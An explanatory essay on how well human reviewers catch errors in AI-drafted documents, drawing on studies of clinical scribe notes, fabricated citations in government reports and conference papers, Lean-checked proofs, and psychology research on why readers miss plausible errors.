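*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu et al., 2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. It divided the changes into 713 edits, some covering several subjects. Tests, procedures and orders appeared in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30%, medications in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Changes to terminology or tone were much less common. In one example, a clinician corrected an impossible dose of an epilepsy drug, changing "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500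 mg BID".

These clinicians were clearly reading for content. But many of their edits added details that a specialist would want and the scribe may never have heard, so an edit is not always a correction. Guo and colleagues sampled only edited notes and did not check whether the drafts or the final versions were correct. Their data therefore show which problems clinicians act on, but not what share of errors clinicians find.

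Only 29 of the 713 edits changed how certain a statement was, for example from "due to" to "likely due to". The drafts may have seldom overstated a diagnosis, or clinicians may have rarely noticed the overstatements, because a note that names the right disease with too much confidence looks much like a correct one. Comparing the final notes with recordings of the visits could show which explanation is right.

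*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* adds that some clinicians use the scribe only for the sections they consider reliable. This is a sensible way to reduce checking if they are right about which sections are reliable.

### False references in government reports

Clinical notes are confidential, but anyone can check a published government report. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the automated system that penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations. The consulting firm Deloitte had written the review for about A$440,000. It cited a nonexistent book and attributed it to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the same university, noticed the citation. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside Crawford's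 field.

Rudge found up to 20 errors, including nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and alerted journalists. The Australian Financial Review reported the problem in August. In October, the department published a corrected version that disclosed Deloitte's use of GPT-4o and listed 127 references instead of 141. Deloitte agreed to repay the last installment of its fee.

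The department maintained that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. But Rudge pointed out that the new version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not rested on any particular source. The Oregon lawyers did something similar when they deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law. Adding real references afterward can support a claim that happens to be true, but someone who starts with the conclusion and then looks for sources is likely to overlook evidence against it.

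In November 2025, The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported at least four false citations in another Deloitte report, a 526-page plan for the province's health workforce that had cost almost C$1.6 million. Researchers named as authors told the site that the papers did not exist. Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations and said it had not used AI to write the report, only to support a small number of citations. If so, a manager who asked whether AI had written the report could have been truthfully told no, but that answer would have been misleading because AI had been used for some citations.

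Journalists also found the errors in the US "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which the White House released in May 2025. The news outlet NOTUS checked the report's more than 500 citations and found that seven were to sources that did not appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as first author of one of these sources, said she had not written it. The Washington Post found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to citations. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the government replaced the report with a corrected version.

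NOTUS also contacted researchers whose cited work was real. The report cited one review as evidence on psychotherapy compared with medication, but one of the review's authors said it had not covered psychotherapy. Searching for the title would not have exposed this misrepresentation, because the review exists.

In all three cases, the people who found the errors had no access to the drafts or to the firms and officials who prepared them. Rudge only needed to know his field well enough to notice that one title was odd. The officials who accepted the reports could have run the same searches before publication.

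### Records and decisions about one person

Social workers' records are harder to check because few people can compare them with what happened. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, published a study of AI transcription tools in social work in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers in England and Scotland who had used the tools. In CELCIS's webinar transcript *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the institute's Oliver Bruff says that several had halved the time they spent on documents, and some could work normal hours for the first time in years. He says others saved only two or three minutes now and then.

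Social workers also told Bruff's team about hallucinations and bias in care records. Interviews can show that such errors occur but not how often, and the councils that use the tools may not know either. The institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

Responsibility nevertheless falls on the social worker. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors in AI-generated notes. Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the institute's finding that social workers accept full responsibility for the tools but differ widely in how accurate they think the tools are.

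Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland requires staff to edit every AI note before it enters the record. Stephen Morgan, who runs its social work services, said at a webinar that managers also check that records are personal to the child or family and do not look AI-written. A social worker can satisfy the editing rule by rewording a greeting, without checking the note for errors. Making a note look less AI-written could also remove a cue that would prompt a later reader to check it. The council could test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some in the notes, as some police report software does.

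Errors vary widely in what a reviewer needs to find them. The first two examples come from *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, which describes a scribe in a Dutch-language heart clinic.

| Error | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|
| The stomach drug pantoprazole becomes "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care" | Reading the note |
| "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiologist's note | Reading the note to become suspicious, and knowledge of the visit to be sure |
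| A report cites a book that nobody wrote | A library catalogue |
| A report cites a review for a treatment it did not cover | The review |
| A discharge summary gives an old test score as current | The patient's record, including the dates |
| A note leaves out a symptom because the interpreter did | Having heard and understood the patient, or a recording |

The last row describes an error that even the clinician may be unable to find. In the simulated visits in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, an interpreter made 20 mistakes, 10 of them in conveying what the patient said. One scribe repeated 8 of those 10 in the note, and the other repeated all 10. A clinician who does not speak the patient's language hears the same mistranslation that the scribe records, so the note will match the clinician's memory of the visit.

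People who read their own files may recognize a false statement at once, but they often read them years later, if ever. Errors are easier to discover in public decisions that rely on public sources. Anyone could look up the cases cited in the Georgia court order in *Payne v. State*, for example, but the public could not check a false sentence about what a child told a social worker that way.

Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, reports that caseworkers at the Disclosure and Barring Service now receive an AI summary with every referral, about 1,200 a month. The service decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in the United Kingdom. Illingworth found no published figure for the summaries' accuracy and does not report an error in any of them. The service has both the summaries and the original evidence, so it could have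 staff compare a random sample and publish the error rate. To find out how many errors remain after review, it would also need to check the caseworkers' final decisions against the evidence.

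## Fabricated references and flawed arguments in research papers

In January 2026, the Canadian company GPTZero published a list of 100 fabricated references in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted the year before. At least three reviewers had read each paper. As with the Deloitte reports, an outsider found the errors by looking up the references after publication. Checking references cannot catch a flawed argument, however. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three mathematical papers because of a single wrong sign.

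### The NeurIPS list

In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues explain that GPTZero used software it sells to scan 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and flag references that the software could not find online. Because some genuine sources are old or unpublished, an employee checked the flags by hand. GPTZero listed a reference only if it had a fault that is common in AI output but rare in human writing, such as an invented title, a guess at the first name behind an initial, or details combined from two real papers. Misspellings and dead links did not count.

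GPTZero profits from concern about fake references. ICLR, another AI conference, has hired it to check submissions (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). But anyone can look up the 100 references it listed, so readers do not have to rely on GPTZero's judgment. The list is a minimum, because the company says it found hundreds.

The conference had told reviewers to flag hallucinations. Its board told Goldman that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. At least one entry on the list seems to fit this explanation. Its authors said a mistake had occurred in generating the reference and supplied the real paper, which has the same first author but a different title.

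How much a false reference damages a paper depends on the sentence it supports. A reference that only credits a well-known method wastes a few minutes of the reader's time, but if the argument relies on a result attributed only to the nonexistent paper, the argument has a gap. GPTZero's list does not include the sentences that the false references support, so readers cannot tell from it how many of the 53 papers have such a gap.

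### Features that made the references look real

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by their most prominent fault.

| Main fault | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 | An article on financial forecasting in a journal that does not exist |
| Real and invented details mixed | 27 | A real paper with two authors missing and another added |
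| Identifier of a different paper | 4 | A working link that opens an unrelated paper |
| Unfilled placeholder | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Plausible title that matches no real work | 1 | A title in a known researcher's field that the researcher never used |

Ansari also recorded a secondary feature for each reference. In 63 cases it was a title that suited the field, and in 29 it was an identifier that belonged to another paper. Someone who clicks the link in one of those 29 sees a real paper and may not notice it is the wrong one. Familiar names can also reassure a reader, as in one reference that credits Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, two well-known AI researchers, with a paper by other people. The only reliable check is to confirm that the title, authors, journal and identifier all belong to the same paper.

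Ansari reports that every reference had at least two kinds of fault, which was inevitable because the method gave each one both a primary and a secondary label.

One of Ansari's explanations is also doubtful. An invented reference on the list had already appeared in a 2024 preprint, and Ansari suggests that a language model learned it there and later reproduced it. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper share a subject and the distinctive name NFL-BA, so the preprint is probably an early version of the same paper. If so, the authors carried the reference over.

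A reader could have caught at least eight of the references on GPTZero's list without opening a database. Two are credited to "Firstname Lastname and Others", one to "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang", and two to names that combine John or Jane with Smith or Doe. Another three have identifiers that end in four X's.

These eight references suggest that many reviewers did not read the reference lists closely. If so, the convincing details in the other references may have made little difference. The *BMJ*'s peer reviewers missed most of the major errors even in a study's methods, which are much more central to their job than checking references.

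Checking a few references at random would not have helped much either, because 49 of the 53 papers have only one or two fabricated references each. The other four papers account for 28 of the 100 fabrications.

### Counting fabricated references

Biomedical journals publish fabricated references too. Topaz and colleagues reported the largest audit of them in a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, covering about 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Badalova and Mayr (2026) describe the audit's method in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. The audit checked 97.1 million references with a publication identifier, such as a DOI. It counted a reference as fabricated if the identifier did not match the cited details and the title appeared in no major database.

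By this standard, 2,810 papers contained 4,046 fabricated references. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026.

The audit left out about 28 million references that had no identifier, and an invented paper may well lack one. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers estimated how many of their flags were correct but not how many fabrications they missed. They also could not determine the cause, which might be AI, deliberate misconduct or paper mills (businesses that sell fake research).

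Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, took a statistical approach. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from four collections: the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. Some genuine references never match, because the source is obscure or the software misreads the title. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and then rose. Zhao and colleagues attribute the excess to hallucination. In simplified form:

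hallucinated references = (unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT) × number of references

By August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN. Extrapolating the trend to the end of the year gives an estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 across the four collections.

Both studies cover PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references there in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in 38 months in their *Lancet* audit. Much of the gap is probably due to the audit requiring evidence against each individual reference.

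Zhao's estimate could be too high if references became harder to match after 2022 for another reason, such as databases not yet having indexed the newest papers. But fields whose papers show more signs of AI writing also have more unmatched references, which supports the researchers' interpretation. The estimate could also be too low, because a real title with invented authors counts as a match. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum, and Zhao's as a rough estimate of the total.

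### Invented works and ordinary slips

When software cannot find a reference, the reference is usually real. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a program failed to verify 939 of 5,514 references in surveys of AI research. Only 5.1% of the 939 appeared not to exist, and most of the other failures came from errors in extracting the text. Counting all 939 as fabricated would have put the fabrication rate at 17% instead of about 0.9%.

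In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) used software to flag 2,950 papers from three conferences on language technology, then checked the flags by hand. They confirmed a fabricated reference in 295 of the papers. The rate was 5% among papers with a single flag and 77% among those with four or more. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025.

RefChecker, a free program, automates more of this work. It looks up each reference in several databases, then searches the web for any it could not resolve (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026, *Phantom References*). It counts a reference as hallucinated only if the work does not exist or the author list is substantially wrong. A wrong year, a minor variant of a name or a preprint that has since appeared in a journal does not count. One large scan cost about four cents per paper.

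By this definition, RefChecker found at least two likely hallucinated references in about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025. GPTZero's list covers only about one in ninety, even though it includes papers with just one hallucinated reference. GPTZero published only some of its findings, and a person had confirmed each of them, whereas RefChecker counted likely cases.

Even a few false alarms could inflate RefChecker's figure. Suppose the program wrongly flags one genuine reference in 200. About 2.6% of papers with 50 genuine references would then have two or more false flags, roughly half the reported rate.

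Badalova and Mayr tried RefChecker on 104 references that they had verified by hand. It found 32 of the 33 problematic ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. The false-alarm rate in the conference scan must have been far lower, since usually fewer than 1% of references in it counted as hallucinated. One possible reason for the difference is that the test included warnings that the strict definition ignores. The test still suggests that someone checking a single paper will find about half of the program's flags to be wrong.

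| Study | Papers | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | Faults typical of AI, confirmed by hand | 1.1% of papers |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | At least two nonexistent works or largely wrong author lists | About 5% of papers |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-technology conferences, 2025 | No such work found, or at least two key details wrong | 2.6% of papers |
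| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers, early 2026 | Mismatched identifier and a title found nowhere | 0.4% of papers |
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | Unmatched titles above the earlier baseline | 0.27% of references |

### How many get through review

Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions. Of the hallucinated references in the preprints, 85.3% were still there after journal review. Review therefore caught at most about 15%, and probably fewer, since authors also cut references for other reasons. This is a lower rate than in any of the experiments with physicians or the *BMJ*'s reviewers, although looking up a title is much easier than spotting a flaw in a clinical trial. Peer reviewers may assume that authors have already checked their references.

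Authors presumably remove many fabricated references before finishing their papers. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 language models on generating computer science citations and found that 14% to 95% of the citations were hallucinated, depending on the model. The rates in finished papers are far lower, so authors must either discard most of the false references or take few references from models.

Small teams seem to catch fewer fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found that hallucination rates fall sharply as the number of authors rises, and that senior authors on affected papers had published less than those on comparable papers. Pfefferkorn's count of small law firms suggested something similar but had no comparison group. With more co-authors, more people might recognize that a title is wrong, and experienced researchers know more of the literature.

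Looking up a title may become a less reliable way to check that a reference is real. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that they could not link to any real publication. A reviewer who searches for a fabricated title may therefore find an entry for it, so reviewers have to open the paper itself to confirm that it exists.

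Opening the cited paper can also reveal that it has been misrepresented. Zhao and colleagues consider this error more common than invented titles, but their method cannot count it.

### A wrong sign in three papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

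A reviewer could have checked every new step in the two dependent papers and still missed the problem, because it came from a faulty step in the earlier paper's proof. The reviewer would have had to find that step, and confirming that the earlier paper existed would not have helped.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up.

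About 45% of the 722 papers came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that the three withdrawn papers had none. This is weak evidence for Lean, because the three withdrawals share one error, and a single error placed at random would have had about a 55% chance of falling among the papers without Lean code. The way Lean checks a proof is a better reason to trust it.

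### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking a proof this way by hand would take far too many steps, so mathematicians write the theorem and its proof as code and have a program check it.

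Suppose a proof replaces a − (b − c) with a − b − c, where the last sign should be a plus. A person reading a long argument can easily miss the error because the line looks like ordinary algebra. The proof assistant Lean rejects the step because it requires a proof that the two expressions are equal, and for ordinary numbers they are equal only when c is zero.

If the whole proof passes, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the code, however long or unfamiliar the argument is and whether a person or a language model wrote it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Lean* that this guarantee depends on a small part of the system, called the kernel, and that other programs can recheck the result. Rechecking matters because the kernel can have faults. Xena mentions a "soundness bug", which can let a false proof through.

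A reader still has to compare the theorem in the code with the one in the paper. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Xena reports that 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, Paper 194 presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from that paper.

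OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees only that a paper comes with Lean code could assume that it does. This mistake is like trusting a misrepresented source, because the proof is real and correct but establishes something other than what the reader assumes.

This comparison is usually far less work than checking the proof. The reader has to understand the theorem and the definitions it uses, which may fill a page, while the computer checks the other fifty pages. Writing the code used to be the main obstacle, but AI has made it practical for mathematicians to formalize their own papers, according to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*. A model's fluency matters much less here than in prose, because the computer rejects an invalid step even if it is persuasive.

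A proof assistant such as Lean cannot fully check most professional documents because their claims depend on facts outside the text. It could confirm that a dose in a clinical note is below a stated maximum, but not that the patient takes the drug. Zhao and colleagues observe that reviewers don't even have the equivalent of a citation index in which to look up a factual claim in a policy memo or clinical note.

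Inferences in such documents are also hard to formalize because they usually rely on unstated assumptions. In the report on speed limits, the step from "collisions fell 10%" to "the limit works" assumes that collisions would not have fallen anyway. If the official stated this assumption as a premise, a computer could confirm that the conclusion follows, but not that the premise is true. But a reviewer who read the premise might remember that collisions also fell 10% on the streets without the new limit.

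## Why readers miss errors in coherent text

Psychologists showed decades ago that people can miss an error in a single short sentence even when they know the correct fact. They have also shown that people miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. There is weaker evidence that easy reading makes readers less careful and that a draft anchors their judgment. Most of the experiments used trivia questions or images, so applying the results to doctors and lawyers takes some guesswork. Many errors also get through because nobody looked anything up.

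### Wrong words that fit

For *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis, people marked statements true or false as fast as they could. Here are three of them to try:

1. Ronald Reagan was an actor before he became the President of the United States.
2. Snow White slept for a hundred years after she pricked her finger.
3. Neil Armstrong was the first man to walk on the moon.

The second statement is false, because the princess who slept for a hundred years was Sleeping Beauty. Someone who marked it true probably knows both stories. But Snow White is also a fairy-tale princess who falls into a deathlike sleep, so she fits the sentence well enough that the error is easy to miss.

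People often miss an error in a question even when they know the correct fact. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, after a question that Erickson and Mattson used in 1981: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. In Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, people missed the error in such questions 52% of the time.

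*Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) describes the leading explanation, which is that readers first compare a sentence loosely with what they know and inspect it closely only if something clashes. Moses passes the loose comparison because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. The illusion disappears if the question names Nixon instead.

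A whole story can make readers miss an error, just as a similar name can. In 1993, Barton and Sanford gave people a short passage about a crash and asked where to bury the survivors. Only 60% noticed that survivors shouldn't be buried. When the question was about "the surviving dead", 23% noticed the error. In another version of the experiment, 80% noticed it when the mention was of a bicycle crash but only 26% when it was a plane crash, presumably because people expect deaths and burials after a plane crash.

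Büttner compiled the results of two decades of such experiments. The table gives the share of errors that people missed in five comparisons.

| Condition | Missed | Condition | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to answer | 52% | Statement to judge true or false | 27% |
| Wrong name closely related to the right one | 29% | Wrong name less closely related | 16% |
| Sentence stresses another word | 34% | Sentence stresses the wrong name | 9% |
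| Instructions balance speed and accuracy | 33% | Instructions stress accuracy | 18% |
| No preparation | 35% | Relevant facts studied beforehand | 31% |

The last row suggests that expertise protects only weakly against this kind of error, since people did little better with the correct facts fresh in their minds. Trying harder helped more, but people told to be accurate still missed almost a fifth of the errors.

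A language model that lacks a fact fills in something likely, so its errors tend to resemble the correct answer, as Moses resembles Noah. For example, the old test scores in the Kyoto discharge summaries belonged to the right patient and the right test. Some evidence suggests that resemblance also makes errors harder to detect in longer texts. *What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?* reports that people were worst at detecting the fraudulent emails that looked most like genuine ones.

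Two experiments in Büttner's table come closer to what a reviewer does. Baker and Wagner (1987) had people underline false information in short factual paragraphs. In sentences with a subordinate clause, people found 80% of the false information placed in the main clause but only 69% of that placed in the subordinate clause. An invented diagnosis should therefore be easier to miss in "The patient, who has diabetes, came in with ankle pain" than in "The patient has diabetes."

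Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) compared people who only had to look for distorted questions with people who also had to answer the undistorted ones. The first group responded correctly to 62% of the distorted questions and the second to 40%, though part of the gap may be because the first group was more willing to call any question distorted. A reviewer who edits a draft while checking it is also doing two tasks at once, like the second group. Steven Howe, the lawyer in *Farris*, spent six hours adding to his draft and missed the false quotations in it. Reading once to edit and again only to look for errors might work better.

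### Text that is easy to read

Another theory is that easy-to-read text feels familiar, and that people are more inclined to believe familiar statements and less inclined to examine them. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), 229 undergraduates judged 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". They judged a statement true more often when it appeared in a highly visible color, such as blue, than in a fainter one, such as yellow.

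Song and Schwarz tested this by giving the Moses question to 32 undergraduates, some in a clear font and some in a gray one that imitates brush strokes. With the clear font, 88% answered "two", compared with 53% with the harder one. In a second experiment, they asked 60 students what swallowed Joshua, although the man in the story is Jonah. With the clear font, 47% named a whale or a fish, compared with 23% with the harder one. Boskovic (2024), in *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)*, repeated the Moses test with 52 people online, and 92% answered "two" with the clear font and 69% with the harder one. Across the three experiments, 72% of people missed the error with the clear font and 46% with the harder one.

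That is a large difference, but it comes from 143 people who each saw one distorted question. It is unclear whether the harder font made them more perceptive or only more doubtful. In the first experiment, that font lowered the share who correctly named Switzerland as the country of cuckoo clocks and pocket knives from 88% to 53%, although nothing was wrong with that question. The replication found no such drop.

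Related effects have disappeared in larger studies. An experiment with 40 people suggested that a hard-to-read font helps people solve counterintuitive math problems. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, in *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems*, pooled it with 16 replication attempts and found no effect. The more than 7,000 participants averaged 1.43 out of 3 with the easy font and 1.42 with the hard one, according to the Learning Scientists (2016), a blog on the psychology of learning. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition* records a similar failure to replicate for logic puzzles. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, varied the color contrast of statements in two studies. People read the high-contrast statements faster but did not believe them more.

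Repetition has a more reliable effect on belief. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It estimates that having seen a statement before increases belief in it by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), after correcting for bias toward small positive studies. A long report often states its main figures in the summary, the body and the conclusion. A reviewer may therefore find a wrong figure more believable on page 9 than on page 1, though the experiments tested separate statements, not reports.

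The most direct test of AI-polished writing is *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, a study by the software company Atlassian. In it, 903 office workers evaluated a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two planted flaws. It had no plan for getting employees to use the new self-help site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the number of requests. Reviewers who read an AI-polished version were 22% less likely to flag the missing plan and 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure than those who read a rough version.

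Reviewers were 2.5 times as likely to rate the polished version as highly finalized. Labeling it an early draft and asking for feedback almost removed the effect, which suggests that many reviewers saw the flaws but were reluctant to object because the document looked finished. Ease of reading can hardly be the reason, because reviewers read the polished version 31% more slowly.

The result is weaker evidence than its sample size suggests. Atlassian doesn't report the underlying detection rates or the false alarms, and a language model sorted the reviewers' written answers. The polished version was probably also longer, since reviewers spent 62% more time on it, more than the slower reading alone would explain. Managers and people over 45 were largely unaffected, so the effect may be weak among the people who usually sign documents.

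### Long and confident answers

Readers may also take length and confident wording as signs of accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 members of the US public. Each participant read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

The researchers scored how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Participants scored about 0.6 when they read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

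In the second set of experiments, with 179 of the participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. People were most confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), less confident with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident with none. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Wording also had a strong effect on confidence, which was highest with "I am sure", lower with "I am somewhat sure", and lowest with "I am not sure".

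Most of these participants knew little about the subjects, so they had to judge mainly by length and tone. A cardiologist reading a note about the heart has much more to go on. The result is more worrying for professionals working outside their specialty, such as Steven Schwartz, the state-court lawyer in *Mata*.

Professional documents also tend to lack the expressions of doubt that helped these readers. A discharge letter, for example, does not usually include phrases like "I am not sure that". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the right one. That knowledge would be more useful to a reviewer, who can look up the doubtful statement.

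### Errors that are rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target object. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later research found the same pattern in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and that the effect has been hard to reduce.

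Some of the evidence on radiologists comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a study in which researchers slipped extra mammograms into the daily work of a 14-radiologist practice. The additions raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognizing an inserted case. The radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers during this daily work than in a laboratory session where cancer was common.

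Serious errors in AI drafts can be about as rare as cancers in screening. In the experimental notes that Asgari and colleagues checked, about 0.65% of sentences contained a major hallucination. Errors were much more common in Biro's experiment, so physicians may catch a smaller share of errors at work than they did in the experiment.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Some think people respond too quickly, because those who can correct their last answer catch many of their misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to wandering attention, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. People may also miss some targets because they are reluctant to report them. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback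 reduce the low prevalence effect*, found that people who were falsely told they had missed cancers then missed fewer, but also raised more false alarms.

If rarity has the same effect on people who review text, they would be less likely to catch each error that a more accurate model makes. An experiment with 300 emails per person offers some support, since attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they were more common. But each email requires only one decision, while a report may contain a hundred statements to check. Nobody seems to have tested how the number of errors in a long AI draft affects the share that reviewers catch.

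*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes a related experiment in which a mock AI drew boxes around letters in images. As the boxes became more accurate, people were more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. They still did better overall because fewer boxes were wrong.

The same could happen with drafts. The number of errors left in a signed document is the number in the draft multiplied by the share that the reviewer misses. Biro's physicians missed two thirds, so their share could grow by at most half, to 100%. If a new model made fewer than two thirds as many errors as the current one, fewer would remain in the documents such reviewers sign, even if they stopped reading the drafts altogether. The share that a very good reviewer misses could grow by a larger factor, so that reviewer could let more errors through with the more accurate model.

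### Reading the draft before forming a view

Reviewers see a draft's answer before they have thought of their own. People who start from someone else's answer may adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The draft may also determine which questions reviewers consider. For example, a physician who reads a competent reply about a child's stomach virus may check the advice on fluids without considering whether the child has a different illness.

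The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The oncologists in Chen's study wrote replies that stayed close to GPT-4's drafts, but they may have kept the text because they liked it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* contrasts clinicians who form hypotheses before they consult an AI with clinicians whose judgment the AI anchors. It calls this contrast a conceptual framework, and no study in it shows that the first group does better with patients. It also notes that gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic failure as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent results.

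Recchia's experiment suggests that forming a view first may do little to protect people from a model's errors. Participants recorded their own answers before talking to the model, but when the model's recorded answer was wrong, they still ended up wrong most of the time. Their first answers were barely better than guesses, though, and people give up guesses easily. A physician might be less willing to give up their own diagnosis.

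Warning reviewers takes less effort than having them think first, but it does not always work. In two of the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people who had read a warning made fewer errors in a classification task. In the third, a general warning did not stop participants from following the AI's wrong suggestions while it was assisting them.

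Researchers could test for anchoring directly by giving every physician the same faulty draft. Half would read it immediately, and half would first spend a minute listing what the reply must contain. If the second group restored more of the missing advice, that would be good evidence of anchoring, or at least that making the list helps. The extra minute would use up some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

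### What checking costs

Reading a legal brief with 20 citations might take half an hour. Confirming that each case exists takes another 40 minutes, at two minutes per case. Checking whether each decision supports the point it is cited for takes five hours, at 15 minutes per decision. Searching for a controlling case that the brief omits has no clear end, because a search that finds nothing may have been too short.

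A busy reviewer will check some statements and judge the rest by how they look. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) observed this in people who evaluated language models' answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-formed but wrong answers pass. Both the tasks and the scoring forms changed between rounds, so the study cannot show how much of the shift in the evaluators' behavior was due to workload.

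Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because nothing in the text prompts a check. To catch one, a reviewer has to know what belongs in the document, think of it unprompted, and notice that it is missing, and can fail at any of these steps.

Williams compares AI drafts with the software that lawyers use to find relevant documents before a trial. That software sorts a fixed set of documents, so researchers can estimate what share of the relevant ones it found. There is no fixed set of points that a brief should contain. Williams also notes that existing studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail but not how likely a lawyer is to notice. One New York judge has identified missing authority as a major problem in AI-generated filings, which sometimes omit appellate decisions that bind the court.

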